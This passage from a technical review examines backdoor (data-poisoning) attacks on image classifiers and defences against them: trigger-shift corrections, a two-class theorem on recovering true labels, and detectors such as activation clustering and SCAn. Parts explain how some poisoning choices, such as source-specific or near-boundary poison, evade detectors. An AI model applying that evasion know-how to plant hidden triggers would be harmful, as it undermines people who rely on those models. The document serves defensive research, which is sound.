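| Generated, few pixels | All-to-all | 91.3% → 89.4% | 89.7% → 1.1% | 1.5% → 89.4% |
| Generated, small overall | One target | 91.3% → 90.1% | 98.9% → 0.4% | 1.1% → 83.8% |
| Generated, small overall | All-to-all | 91.3% → 86.4% | 86.2% → 1.7% | 1.9% → 85.2% |
| Single pixel | One target | 91.4% → 90.6% | 89.1% → 1.0% | 10.2% → 88.6% |
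| Single pixel | All-to-all | 90.6% → 89.2% | 85.5% → 2.3% | 5.9% → 88.1% |
| Image warping | One target | 90.3% → 89.5% | 91.5% → 0.4% | 7.7% → 85.3% |
| Image warping | All-to-all | 89.9% → 87.9% | 82.2% → 1.9% | 7.1% → 86.1% |

In the one-target attacks, source inference accuracy after the correction was within about six percentage points of clean accuracy. The correction applies the same operation to every image and does not use the test image's true class, so the class information must have come from the image through the network's activations.

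Recovery was much weaker for two triggers that cover the whole image. With a cartoon picture blended faintly over each image, the correction cut the attack success rate from 97.3% to 12.8% but raised source inference accuracy only to 62.5%. With a faint wave pattern, attack success fell from 99.9% to 1.6%, but source inference accuracy reached only 33.6%, so about 65% of the images were assigned to a class that was neither the target nor the source. Testing the same images on a clean network would help show whether the wave had obscured their content or the backdoored network had lost it.

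The results also do not show which layers retain information about the true class, because the method corrects layers throughout the network. Correcting an early layer can keep a later one from suppressing the stop-sign features, as can the weight changes that Karayalçin and colleagues made. The corrected network may then output "stop" even if the original penultimate activations contained no information about the stop sign.

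### The two-class theorem

Li and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, source inference accuracy falls as the distribution of triggered activations moves away from the clean one. The setting has two equally common classes. Clean inputs from the source class follow a normal distribution with mean −μ, and those from the target class follow one with mean +μ. Both have variance σ² in every direction. Triggered inputs also follow a normal distribution, with variance σ_b² and mean

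−μ + ε

where ε is the shift that the trigger causes.

The network has one hidden layer with batch normalisation and a linear output layer. For an input x, hidden neuron j has the activation

aⱼ(x) = γⱼ(wⱼ · x − mⱼ)/√vⱼ + βⱼ

Here wⱼ is the neuron's list of weights, mⱼ and vⱼ are the stored mean and variance, and γⱼ and βⱼ are two further trained numbers. If the trigger leaves the variance unchanged, the full correction replaces the stored mean with

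mⱼ* = mⱼ + wⱼ · ε

The correction subtracts what the trigger added to the neuron's activation, so triggered inputs then have the same distribution of activations as clean source inputs. If the variances differ, the correction also rescales the activation.

The theorem covers partial corrections as well. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much of the divergence remains, with 0 for the full correction and 1 for the original network. The stored mean becomes αmⱼ + (1 − α)mⱼ*, and the stored standard deviation changes in the same way. The theorem states that source inference accuracy falls steadily as α rises, under three conditions:

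- the network's error rate on each clean class is below one half;
- the attack success rate is above one half;
- triggered inputs vary no more than clean ones, so σ_b ≤ σ.

The reason is easiest to see when the variances are equal. Let A be the average lead of the source score over the target score for clean source inputs, B the amount by which the trigger reduces that lead, and s the lead's standard deviation. Then

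source inference accuracy = Φ((A − αB)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The condition on the error rate makes A positive, and the condition on attack success makes B larger than A. Increasing α therefore lowers the accuracy. With A = 2, B = 4 and s = 1, for example, accuracy is 97.7% after the full correction, 50% halfway and 2.3% in the original network.

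The condition on the variances is unnecessary. Even when the variances differ, the argument of Φ is linear in α and goes from positive at α = 0 to negative at α = 1, so it decreases throughout.

However, the model assumes that source residue exists, which an experiment would need to show. In the model, a triggered input is a source input plus a shift, and the hidden layer is linear, so the trigger cannot switch off source features. In real networks it can, as Zeng and colleagues found in language models. If a neuron has the same activation for every triggered image, subtracting a constant cannot restore the differences between the images.

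Because the model has only two classes, recovering the source class is also indistinguishable from disabling the backdoor: any triggered input not classified as the target class must be classified as the source class. A network that gave every triggered input the source label, regardless of its content, would have a source inference accuracy of 100%.

Finally, α describes only one way of reducing the divergence, and other ways need not follow the same rule. Li and colleagues compared their correction with Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that fine-tunes the network on images that contain the estimated trigger but keep their true labels. For the one-target patch attack, Neural Cleanse left a smaller divergence in the penultimate layer (0.0045 against 0.0291) but had lower source inference accuracy (85.3% against 88.4%). Li and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to fine-tuning on little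 clean data, which reduced the network's accuracy overall.

### Reading the penultimate layer directly

In an all-to-all attack, triggered images from different classes receive different labels, so their penultimate activations must differ. Anyone who knows the attack can infer a triggered image's source class from its label, and would be right as often as the attack succeeds, which was 82% to 90% of the time in the table. But this information may no longer take the form of source-class features. A triggered 3 might produce the same activations as a genuine 4, and its source class could then be inferred only by someone who knew the image was triggered.

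The most direct test for one-target attacks is in an earlier paper by the same group, *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). The group recorded the penultimate activations of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks without changing the networks. For each class except the target, they added an estimated trigger to 100 clean images and fitted a probability distribution to the resulting activations. For the target class, they did the same without adding the trigger. They then assigned each new image to the class whose distribution made its activations most likely. The method is meant for images that the network has already labelled as the target class.

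The table shows results for attacks with poison from all nine other classes. A random guess among those nine would be right about 11% of the time. The last column gives source inference accuracy after fine-tuning with Neural Cleanse, at the learning rate that worked best.

| Trigger | Triggered images detected | Source class identified from unchanged activations | Source class after fine-tuning |
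|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 100.0% | 69.5% | 87.7% |
| Single pixel | 94.5% | 63.2% | 89.6% |
| White square | 99.9% | 89.5% | 80.9% |

The penultimate layer therefore kept enough information to identify the true class of most triggered images. The figures probably underestimate how much it kept, because the method had only 100 examples per class to describe activations with hundreds of dimensions, and it learned from an estimated trigger instead of the real one.

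In the same networks, the method identified fewer source classes from each of the four layers just before the penultimate one. Because the penultimate layer depends on those layers, they must have contained the source-class information in a form that was harder for this method to use.

Fine-tuning results are harder to interpret because the weights change and the results can depend heavily on the settings. For the white square, source inference accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 11% to 81% across six learning rates. Low accuracy may therefore come from a poor repair even when the original activations held information about the source class. In this case, reading the unchanged activations worked better than the best fine-tuned network.

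The subtraction experiment in *Kill it with FIRE* is also evidence of source information late in the network. Subtracting the average shift after the last block, where little more than the final layer remains, still restored the correct label for most images with a patch and about half of those with a blended pattern. In both experiments, the amount of source information depended on the trigger.

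Another direct test would be to retrain only the final layer. *PBP* (2024), a paper on repairing malware classifiers, includes this method in its comparisons under the name *linear probe*. The feature extractor stays frozen, so the new final layer can use only what the existing activations contain. To measure source residue, researchers would have to train this layer on triggered images with their true labels and test it on new triggered images. A defender usually has only clean images, and a final layer trained on those could classify clean images well while still responding to the trigger.

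Other repairs change both the feature extractor and the final layer. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) pushes the final layer's weights away from their original values so that the features change too. Even if such a repair restored the true labels, it would not show that the original features had encoded the true class.

### The source class's score

Class scores offer another kind of evidence. If the trigger only overpowers the source features, the source class should often have the second-highest score when an attack succeeds. Results from Li and colleagues in 2023 weakly support this. When the one-target attacks failed before the correction, the model assigned between 91% and 96% of the images to their source class. But the trigger may have failed on these images because their source features were unusually strong, so they provide little evidence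 about images on which it worked. No published study seems to have measured how the source class usually ranks when an attack succeeds.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, estimated how the trigger changes each class's score. They computed the trigger's average direction, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did, and multiplied it by the final layer's weights. They report a large increase in the target class's score and little change in the others. This fits extractor A in the invented stop sign network, which leaves the stop score unchanged.

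They also moved the activations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images step by step along this direction. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the activations had moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them. The trigger evidently shifts most images' activations farther than is necessary to change the label, so it could change the label without weakening any source features.

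However, the average shift can hide a large drop in each image's source score. Suppose the trigger lowers the score of an image's own class by 5 and leaves the other non-target scores unchanged. Averaged over images from ten equally common classes, each non-target class's score falls by only 0.5. To rule this out, researchers would have to calculate the shift separately for each source class. In addition, the plot that Abad and colleagues cite for the pattern of scores shows only the target class's probability.

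### Recent repairs that model the trigger as a shift

Several repair methods from 2025 and 2026 also treat the trigger as a shift in activation space, but most do not measure how often they recover the true label.

Iwahana and colleagues base their repair on *trigger-activated changes*, the differences between a neuron's activation with the trigger and without it. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure these changes, so the method uses the minimal vector needed to reach each class. The class with an unusually short vector is the likely target. In a CIFAR-10 network with a patch trigger, the target class's vector was 2.35 standard deviations shorter than the average over all classes, while the next shortest was 0.44 standard deviations below the average.

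The method then adds the target class's vector to the activations of clean images and fine-tunes the network to classify the shifted activations by the images' true labels. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. Like the two-class theorem, the method assumes that triggered activations consist of all the clean features plus a shift. The paper reports clean accuracy, attack success rate and a score that combines the two, but not source inference accuracy, which could have tested this assumption.

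*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) approximates the trigger's shift separately for each source class. It represents every class by a *prototype*, an average of its clean activations, and uses the direction from the source prototype to the target prototype as the approximation. This direction aligned well with the trigger's actual shift in the network's last convolutional layer. The repair fine-tunes the network while penalising movement in this direction. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 88.9% to 0.8%, and clean accuracy from 92.3% to 90.7%. This paper does not report recovered true labels either.

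A high alignment does not show that the trigger removes source features, even though moving from one prototype to another involves losing the source class's features and gaining the target's. In the invented network, the average clean stop sign is (4, 0, 0) and the average speed limit sign is (0, 5.5, 0), so the direction between them is (−4, 5.5, 0). A trigger that added 5.5 to the speed limit feature and left the stop-sign feature, and so the whole source residue, intact would have a cosine similarity of 0.81 with that direction.

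A low attack success rate cannot replace a measurement of recovered labels. The wave pattern showed this, and Li and colleagues (2023) report a more extreme case. One of the other repair methods they tested reduced the success of an all-to-all attack to 0% but assigned only 10% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to their source class, the same share as giving every image one label.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why a trigger may start to produce a different wrong label after a repair trains a text classifier to make larger errors on poisoned examples. Such training lowers the target class's score and raises every other class's score in proportion to that class's current probability, but it doesn't identify the true class.

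Their own method trains the network to give the same output, and similar internal activations, for a text with and without the trigger. They report better accuracy on triggered texts than earlier methods achieved, and this accuracy measures how often the true label is recovered. Two of their three data sets have only two classes, so on those, as in the two-class theorem, stopping the attack also restores the true label.

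Abad and colleagues found another problem with judging repairs by the original trigger. Two repair methods reduced that trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 21% or less. But other image changes, designed to move the activations in the trigger's direction, still produced the target label for 63% to 87% of images. They too measured attack success and clean accuracy, but not how often the true label returned.

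The measurements from 2021 and 2023 are therefore still the most informative about residual source-class features in one-target attacks. The later methods assume the same kind of shift, but their success does not confirm that source-class features remain after it.

### Why recoverable information need not separate the poison

Separability means that triggered images can be told apart from clean ones. Recovering the source class means telling triggered images of different source classes apart, and either can be possible in a network without the other.

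Suppose stop signs usually stand in towns and warning signs on open roads, while speed limit signs are equally common in both. Suppose also that a backdoored network represents stickered signs the same way as real speed limit signs, except for the background. One activation is about 1 for towns and about −1 for open roads. Someone who knows a sign has the sticker can use this activation to guess whether it is a stop sign or a warning sign. But clean speed limit signs also produce both values, so this activation cannot be used to identify poisoned images.

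A difference between source classes may be too small for an unsupervised method to find, even if clean target images do not share it. Suppose 10% of the images with a label are poisoned, half from each of two source classes. Along one direction, the poisoned images from the two classes average −3 and 3, the clean images average 0, and each group has a variance of 1. A classifier trained on the source labels could tell the two poisoned groups apart with 99.9% accuracy, but the total variance in this direction is only 1.9. If lighting conditions cause a variance of 25 in another direction, spectral signatures will use that direction, and two-means clustering will probably split the images by lighting.

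The reverse is possible too, as with extractor B, which leaves a wide gap but no source residue.

Measurements on real networks also show that triggered images can be easy to detect even when their source class is harder to identify. In 2021 experiments by Li and colleagues, the source class was much easier to identify with the white square (89.5%) than with the faint chessboard (69.5%), but their method detected nearly every triggered image in both cases.

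## Whether separation follows the source content

If leftover source-class features produce the gap between poisoned and genuine images, the gap should change when the source content changes. Researchers have varied the content by putting the same trigger on different images and by training networks in which the trigger works only on images of a chosen class.

### The same trigger on different images

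He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, measured two distances for each poisoned CIFAR-10 image, both in the penultimate layer:

- dₒ is the distance between the image without the trigger and the average of its true class, in a clean network.
- dₜ is the distance between the image with the trigger and the average of the clean target images, in the backdoored network.

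The more typical an image was of its true class, the farther it ended up from the target class once it had the trigger. This negative correlation appeared both for a patch trigger and for a pattern blended over the whole image. He et al. show the distances in plots without averages or a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the effect is hard to judge.

All the images in each plot had the same trigger and target class and went through the same backdoored network. If the trigger alone had determined the activations, dₜ would not have depended on how typical an image was. The image content therefore still influenced the activations, though not necessarily through source features. A cat that looks a little like a dog has weaker cat features and stronger dog features than other cats, and either difference could bring it closer to the dog average. The network may also respond more strongly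 to the trigger on a very typical cat, because there is more evidence of a cat to outweigh.

To explain the pattern, He and colleagues analysed a simple model in which the trigger adds the same vector a to the activations x of every image. Each class fills a disc of radius r, and the target class is centred on zero. With many images, the squared Mahalanobis distance between a poisoned image and the target class approaches

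4‖x + a‖² / r²

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from a group relative to the group's own spread.

But an equal shift does not by itself predict the correlation. Suppose the source class is centred 6 units from the target, both discs have a radius of 2, and the trigger moves every image 3 units straight towards the target. An image at the centre of the source class ends up 3 units from the target's centre, one on the near edge 1 unit away, and one on the far edge 5 units away. The two edge images have the same dₒ, since each started 2 units from its own class's average. If images were spread evenly in all directions, those with a larger dₒ would end up slightly farther from the target on average, not nearer. The measured correlation suggests that unusual images tend to lean towards other classes, or that the trigger moves some images farther than others.

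He and colleagues also compared two sets of poisoned images, one chosen at random and the other from near the boundary between the source and target classes. In two-dimensional t-SNE plots, the near-boundary images lay closer to genuine target images. This fits the idea that the gap follows the source content, but a different network was trained on each set, so the trigger component may also have changed. An image near the boundary needs only a small shift to change its label, so the network can fit it with a weaker response to the trigger. Consistent with this, the patch trigger succeeded less often in the network trained on near-boundary images (93.6% compared with 99.9%).

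The content that matters here is the features the network has learned. In a backdoored network, He et al. found no obvious relation between how far an image is from its class average in pixels and how far it is in activations.

### A trigger that works on one class

Most backdoors are *source-agnostic*, meaning the trigger works on images of any class. In a *source-specific* backdoor, the trigger works only on images of chosen classes. Tang and colleagues trained such networks on traffic signs by including some triggered images from other classes with their correct labels. The trigger alone then no longer predicted the target class, so the network had to use the sign as well.

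In one network with a single source class, the trigger changed the label of 97.0% of signs from that class but only 12.1% of signs from other classes. In further runs, the rate for the source class stayed between 96.3% and 98.0%, while the rate for other classes fell as low as 4.7%. In the source-agnostic networks, the trigger changed the label of more than half of all signs.

In an all-to-all attack, triggered images of different classes can receive different labels, so the penultimate-layer activations must depend on the true class. They don't have to in a source-agnostic backdoor, because all triggered images receive the target label.

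Tang and colleagues plotted the activations on two principal components and found that poisoned and genuine images formed separate groups in a source-agnostic network but mingled in a source-specific one. A simple account based on source residue would predict a gap at least as wide in the source-specific network, because that network depends more on source features.

The correctly labelled triggered images may explain why the visible gap shrinks under these conditions. A network that responded to the trigger strongly enough to outweigh any sign would misclassify these images, so training discourages such a response. The smaller gap suggests that much of the gap in ordinary backdoors comes from the trigger. Qi and colleagues also found weaker separation when networks had to combine the trigger with the image's content.

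However, a network can use source features without keeping them through to the penultimate layer. Earlier layers might combine stop-sign features with the sticker and pass on something that resembles a speed limit sign. We can show this in the invented stop sign network by adding a third class, warning signs, and setting each class's score equal to its feature. Suppose the sticker adds 3 to any sign's speed limit feature and subtracts up to 3 from its stop feature.

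| Input | Stop feature | Speed limit feature | Warning feature | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed limit sign | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | Speed limit |
| Clean stop sign | 4 | 0 | 0 | Stop |
| Stickered stop sign | 1 | 3 | 0 | Speed limit |
| Clean warning sign | 0 | 0 | 4 | Warning |
| Stickered warning sign | 0 | 3 | 4 | Warning |

The stickered stop sign is 2.7 from the average speed limit sign, and the two stickered signs are 4.1 apart. Under extractor B, which drops the source features and passes on a strong sticker signal, the stickered stop sign is 6.8 from the average speed limit sign, and stickered signs of different classes have identical representations. Dependence on the true class can therefore increase while the gap to the target class shrinks. The smaller gap is evidence against source residue as the main cause of separation, but not against its existence.

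Tests of the networks' outputs also suggest that the trigger was no longer dominant. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that moves images of every class to one label. It identified the target class in only 6.5% of 1,376 source-specific networks trained on traffic signs. In five other networks, Tang and colleagues found that the smallest such pattern shrank as the trigger worked on a larger share of all signs.

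STRIP tests a suspicious image by laying it over others. At a setting that caught 95% of triggered images, it wrongly flagged 1.8% of clean traffic signs when the backdoor was source-agnostic and 75.4% when it was source-specific. To help STRIP, Tang and colleagues then overlaid suspicious images only on images from the source class. The false alarm rate fell from 75.4% to 54.2%, and from 21.6% to 11.3% in a similar test on CIFAR-10. The trigger evidently had a more consistent effect when the second image also supplied source content. Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the overlay damaging some of the source features.

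### What two principal components can hide

Poisoned and genuine images may have different activations even though the two groups overlap in the plot. The directions in which the data vary most are not necessarily the ones that best separate the groups.

Suppose a tenth of the images with a label are poisoned, and they lie 5 units from the rest along a direction in which each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. The groups are ten standard deviations apart, but the total variance in this direction is only

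0.5² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 2.5

If differences in pose and lighting produce variances of 9 and 4 in two other directions, the plot will show those two directions, and the poisoned images will appear mixed with the clean ones.

Activation clustering keeps ten components, but it examines the images of one label at a time, so it has no independent measure of how much images of a class normally vary. On the source-specific traffic sign networks, the silhouette scores of its clusters did not clearly distinguish the target class from clean classes.

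### Identity and variation

To find differences that such methods miss, Tang and colleagues built a detector called SCAn, short for *statistical contamination analyzer*. It models each activation vector r as the sum of two parts:

r = μₖ + e

Here μₖ is the *identity* of class k, which all images in the class share, and e is the *variation* in a particular image. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) illustrates this with face recognition, where the features that distinguish one person from another belong to the identity, and size and orientation belong to the variation.

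The model assumes that variation follows the same distribution in every class. People smile and turn their heads in similar ways, so a defender can learn what normal variation looks like from all classes together. Poison in one class then has little effect on the estimate.

If a label contains poison, its images should have two identities instead of one:

r = μ₁ + e for genuine images

r = μ₂ + e for poisoned images

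The defender first uses a small set of clean images to estimate S, the covariance matrix of the variation. An iterative procedure separates the identities from the variation and re-estimates both until they settle. The defender then tries to split the images of each label into two groups. Starting from a random split, the algorithm estimates the two identities and finds the direction that best separates them:

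S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

Multiplying by the inverse of S gives less weight to directions in which images normally vary a lot, such as pose or lighting. The algorithm then reassigns each image to a group according to its position along the resulting direction, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.

Two identities always fit the data at least as well as one, so the defender has to ask how much better they fit. Write D²(r, μ) for (r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ), the squared distance between r and μ relative to normal variation. The likelihood-ratio statistic for a label is

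J = sum over its images of [D²(r, μ) − D²(r, μⱼ)]

where μ is the single identity fitted to the whole label and μⱼ is the identity of the image's own group. J is twice the logarithm of how much more probable the data are with two identities than with one. If the identities are simply the averages of their groups, and the groups contain n₁ and n₂ images, this reduces to

J = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × D²(μ₁, μ₂)

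In the example with pose and lighting, the groups are ten standard deviations apart, and J is 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 per image. A clean class also gets a positive score, because an algorithm can always split it in two. Splitting one normally distributed group in half gives about 0.64 per image. SCAn therefore compares the classes after rescaling J, and flags those whose scores are unusually far from the median.

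### How well the test separates poison

Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with activation clustering on 1,376 traffic sign networks and 320 CIFAR-10 networks for each kind of backdoor. SCAn used 1,000 clean test images to estimate the variation. The table gives the share of clean classes that each method wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of the target classes.

| Data set | Backdoor | Activation clustering | SCAn |
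|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Source-agnostic | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB | Source-specific | 77.5% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Source-agnostic | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Source-specific | 21.1% | 0% |

The poisoned images in the source-specific networks could therefore still be distinguished from genuine ones. SCAn could also classify images individually after processing about 50 triggered ones. When it detected 95% of triggered images, it wrongly flagged 0.32% of clean traffic signs and 0.47% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so the difference was large enough to identify most poisoned images individually.

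Qi and colleagues later repeated the source-specific attack on CIFAR-10 and found a notable separation in a t-SNE plot, even without a specialised test. They suggest that the result differs from the earlier plot because their network trained on randomly altered copies of the images, a standard technique. The earlier plot also used two principal components, which can miss local groups that t-SNE shows.

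Their detection results again depended on the method. Averaged over three runs, SCAn and SPECTRE both removed all the poisoned images, while spectral signatures removed 62.9% and activation clustering 33.1%. Activation clustering removes whole clusters, so it may have removed nearly all the poisoned images in one run and none in the other two.

In one of Fortier and colleagues' attacks on newer speech models, which targeted recognition of a speaker's age, the poisoned recordings formed no apparent cluster in a plot of principal components. The plot alone cannot show whether a test that accounted for normal variation would have found them.

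### What the second identity contains

SCAn fits μ₂ to whatever the poisoned images have in common, which includes the trigger's average effect. Tang and colleagues describe these images as coming from another class, with an identity of their own, but the algorithm doesn't require μ₂ to match the identity of the source class. SCAn's success therefore doesn't by itself support the simple residue account.

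In the earlier notation for the four groups of images, μ₁ estimates m(t) and μ₂ estimates m(s,τ). Their difference is the whole gap G, and J depends only on the size of G relative to normal variation and on the number of images in each group. Like the lemma behind spectral signatures, J therefore cannot show whether the content or the trigger produced the gap. To begin separating their contributions, researchers could check whether μ₂ lies in the direction of the clean source class's average, but Tang and colleagues did not report this comparison.

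Content alone can raise a class's score. In a face recognition network, Tang and colleagues found that classes containing both baby and adult photographs of the same person scored higher than other clean classes, but still well below poisoned ones. The activations retained some difference between the baby and adult photographs even though the labels did not require the network to distinguish them.

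*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) describes an attack that hides an entire undeclared class under the label of a known class. The attack uses no trigger, so any gap can come only from content. The detector has only the trained network and a few clean images of the known classes. It searches for features that lead to a label but are not among that class's own features, much as Yang and colleagues did for triggers. From these features, it can identify the affected label and produce visual evidence of what the hidden class looked like.

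The network had therefore learned recognisable features of a class that never had its own label. But as with the merged CIFAR-10 classes, its training did not require it to suppress them. A network trained on dirty-label poison, by contrast, must outweigh or remove the source features.

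## How the result varies with layer, dataset and poisoning scheme

The same kind of attack can leave a wide gap between poisoned and genuine images in one network and almost none in another, and the gap can also change from layer to layer within a network. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate for *FLARE*, a paper on removing poisoned examples from training data. They used a small patch as the trigger and an all-to-all scheme, then made t-SNE plots of 2,000 samples at several layers. In the paper's latest version (June 2025), poisoned samples are separate from clean ones in the shallow and middle layers, but the separation fades in deeper layers.

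This seems to conflict with the 2018 MNIST experiment, in which clustering the last hidden layer's activations found nearly all the poisoned inputs. Both experiments used much the same poisoning scheme, with every class receiving poisoned inputs from another class, so the scheme alone cannot explain the difference. But the data, the networks and the researchers' methods of looking for separation differed.

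### One plot for all labels

Chen and colleagues clustered the images of one label at a time, whereas Hou and colleagues plotted all the labels together. Within one label, the poisoned and clean images differ in both content and trigger. Across all ten labels, the poisoned and clean groups contain the same ten classes in about equal shares, so a difference in class mix cannot explain a gap between the groups. The separation in the shallow and middle layers is therefore evidence of a trigger component, but it does not test for source residue.

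The pooled gap should also shrink as the trigger takes effect. Let m(k) be the clean average of class k, and suppose that in some deep layer the trigger moves images of each class to the average of the next class. The average movement over all ten classes is then

(1/10) × [(m(1) − m(0)) + (m(2) − m(1)) + … + (m(0) − m(9))] = 0

so the pooled poisoned and clean averages coincide. Earlier layers may respond to the patch in the same way in every image, which would keep the groups apart there.

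Even a gap between clean and poisoned images that exists within every label can be hard to see when the labels are pooled. Suppose the clean images of each label lie at one point and the poisoned ones at another point 5 units away, in a direction common to all labels. Suppose also that the clean points of different labels are 30 units apart. The silhouette score for poisoned against clean images is 1 within each label but only about 0.03 for all labels together, because most of the pooled distances are between images with different labels.

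Detection results in *FLARE* suggest that some gap did survive. On the all-to-all patch attack, activation clustering flagged 0.04% of the poisoned images and 10.02% of the clean ones. With 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images poisoned, that would be 2 poisoned and about 4,500 clean images. If the clusters had been unrelated to the poison, the method would have flagged about 500 poisoned images. The last hidden layer therefore still distinguished poisoned from clean images to some extent, at least for the labels in which the method flagged a cluster, but the method flagged the wrong clusters.

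### Distances in t-SNE and PCA plots

To keep near neighbours together, the t-SNE algorithm gives each pair of points i and j at distance d(i, j) a neighbour weight

p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all points k other than i. The width σᵢ depends on a setting called the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. The algorithm then arranges the points in two dimensions so that a similar set of weights, computed from distances in the plot, matches the original weights as closely as it can.

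Adding the same constant C to every squared distance does not change these weights, because the factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) cancels between the numerator and the denominator. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no separation.

For example, suppose two large groups have squared distances of 1 within each group and 9 between them. The ordinary distances are 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is 0.67. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance changes the ordinary distances to about 31.64 and 31.76 and reduces the score to 0.004, but t-SNE can produce the same plots. Clear clusters in a t-SNE plot can therefore reflect a real difference in which points are near each other without showing how large the gap between the clusters is. This weakens the comparison by He and colleagues,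 who judged from t-SNE plots of two networks that near-boundary poison lay closer to genuine target images.

Clusters in the data can also be missing from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both groups clearly. When they added one point at the average of the data, the clusters disappeared from the plot, because that point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. Adding the point hardly changed a plot made by principal component analysis (PCA).

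*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) proves that t-SNE shows roughly spherical, well-separated clusters if the number of clusters is far below the fifth root of the number of points. The fifth root of 2,000 is about 4.6, so the theorem does not cover a 2,000-point plot with ten labels. The same paper suggests setting the perplexity near the expected cluster size. If a tenth of the 2,000 samples in *FLARE* were poisoned, each label had about 20 poisoned samples and 180 clean ones, so no single perplexity would suit both.

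A PCA plot projects points onto two principal components, which can shorten the distances between them but never lengthen them. If the plot keeps the original units, the real distance between two group averages is therefore at least as large as the distance shown.

PCA is also better than t-SNE at showing distant outliers. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds separate, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. They also proved that in a large data set, a finished t-SNE plot can separate one point from the others by at most about 3.3 times the others' width, however far away it was originally. A small group of poisoned images could therefore be much farther from the clean ones than they appear in a t-SNE plot.

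Neither kind of plot shows whether a gap comes from source residue or from the trigger component.

### The same scheme in different networks

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied activation clustering to two kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. Its all-to-all attacks relabelled each poisoned image as the next class, as in the MNIST experiment. It also tested attacks that relabelled images from five classes as the other five. The table gives the share of poisoned and clean images that clustering flagged.

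| Network | Trigger | Scheme | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | Patch | All-to-all | 28.8% | 4.5% |
| VGG19-BN | Patch | All-to-all | 79.5% | 0.02% |
| PreAct-ResNet18 | Faint pattern, different for each image | All-to-all | 50.0% | 2.7% |
| VGG19-BN | Faint pattern, different for each image | All-to-all | 99.4% | 0.9% |
| PreAct-ResNet18 | Patch | Five classes to five others | 97.5% | 0.7% |
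| PreAct-ResNet18 | Faint pattern, different for each image | Five classes to five others | 99.4% | 0.04% |

The VGG result for the patch is what we would expect if clustering had isolated nearly all the poison in eight of the ten labels and flagged nothing in the other two. All-to-all poisoning on CIFAR-10 can therefore leave a gap about as clear as the one on MNIST. The choice of network seems to matter a great deal. However, the paper lists identical accuracy and attack success figures for both networks, which looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how well the VGG networks had learned the backdoors.

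In the five-class attacks, each poisoned label contained about 1,000 poisoned images instead of 500, which may have made the clusters easier to find. All images from the five target classes also kept their correct labels. These differences could affect either the gap or the method's ability to find it.

A low detection rate can have causes other than a small gap. When Yuan and colleagues gave all the patch-triggered images one target label, activation clustering flagged nothing in the ResNet, while SCAn found 96.0% of the poison. They suggest that there was too much poison for clustering. About half the images with the target label were poisoned, so the poisoned cluster would not have looked unusually small. In the all-to-all attacks, SCAn found nothing, probably because it flags labels that differ from the others, and every label contained poison.

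All these figures measure the whole gap within a label, whatever its cause. One possible explanation for the variation is the networks' depth. Neural collapse, for example, may draw images with the same label closer together in the last hidden layer of some networks than of others.

### Where in the network the gap is widest

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li tracked the gap across the layers of ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 networks in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, a 2024 summary of their earlier paper. They trained both architectures on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic signs in GTSRB, with six attacks. At each layer, they averaged the activations of clean test images from the target class. They then measured the cosine similarity between this average and the activations of other test images, some clean and some triggered, that the network assigned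 to that class.

In the first half of a typical network, the directions of clean and triggered images diverged with depth. In the second half, clean images began to approach the target average before triggered ones did, so the gap was usually widest a little before the end of the network. Triggered images then moved towards the target average, which Jebreel and colleagues interpret as the point where the trigger takes effect. In a MobileNetV2 trained on GTSRB with a patch trigger, the two groups had similar directions by the last layer of the feature extractor.

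PCA plots of that layer also showed poor separation on GTSRB, for both the patch and a pattern blended over the whole image. Overlap in two components is weak evidence of poor separation, but detection tests supported it. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* compares three detectors on the patch attack, using either the last feature layer or earlier layers chosen from the behaviour of clean images. The cosine method flags an image if the direction of its feature vector is unusually far from the average for clean target-class images.

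| Detector | Last feature layer: triggered flagged | Last feature layer: clean flagged | Chosen layers: triggered flagged | Chosen layers: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.3% | 8.8% | 96.3% | 7.7% |
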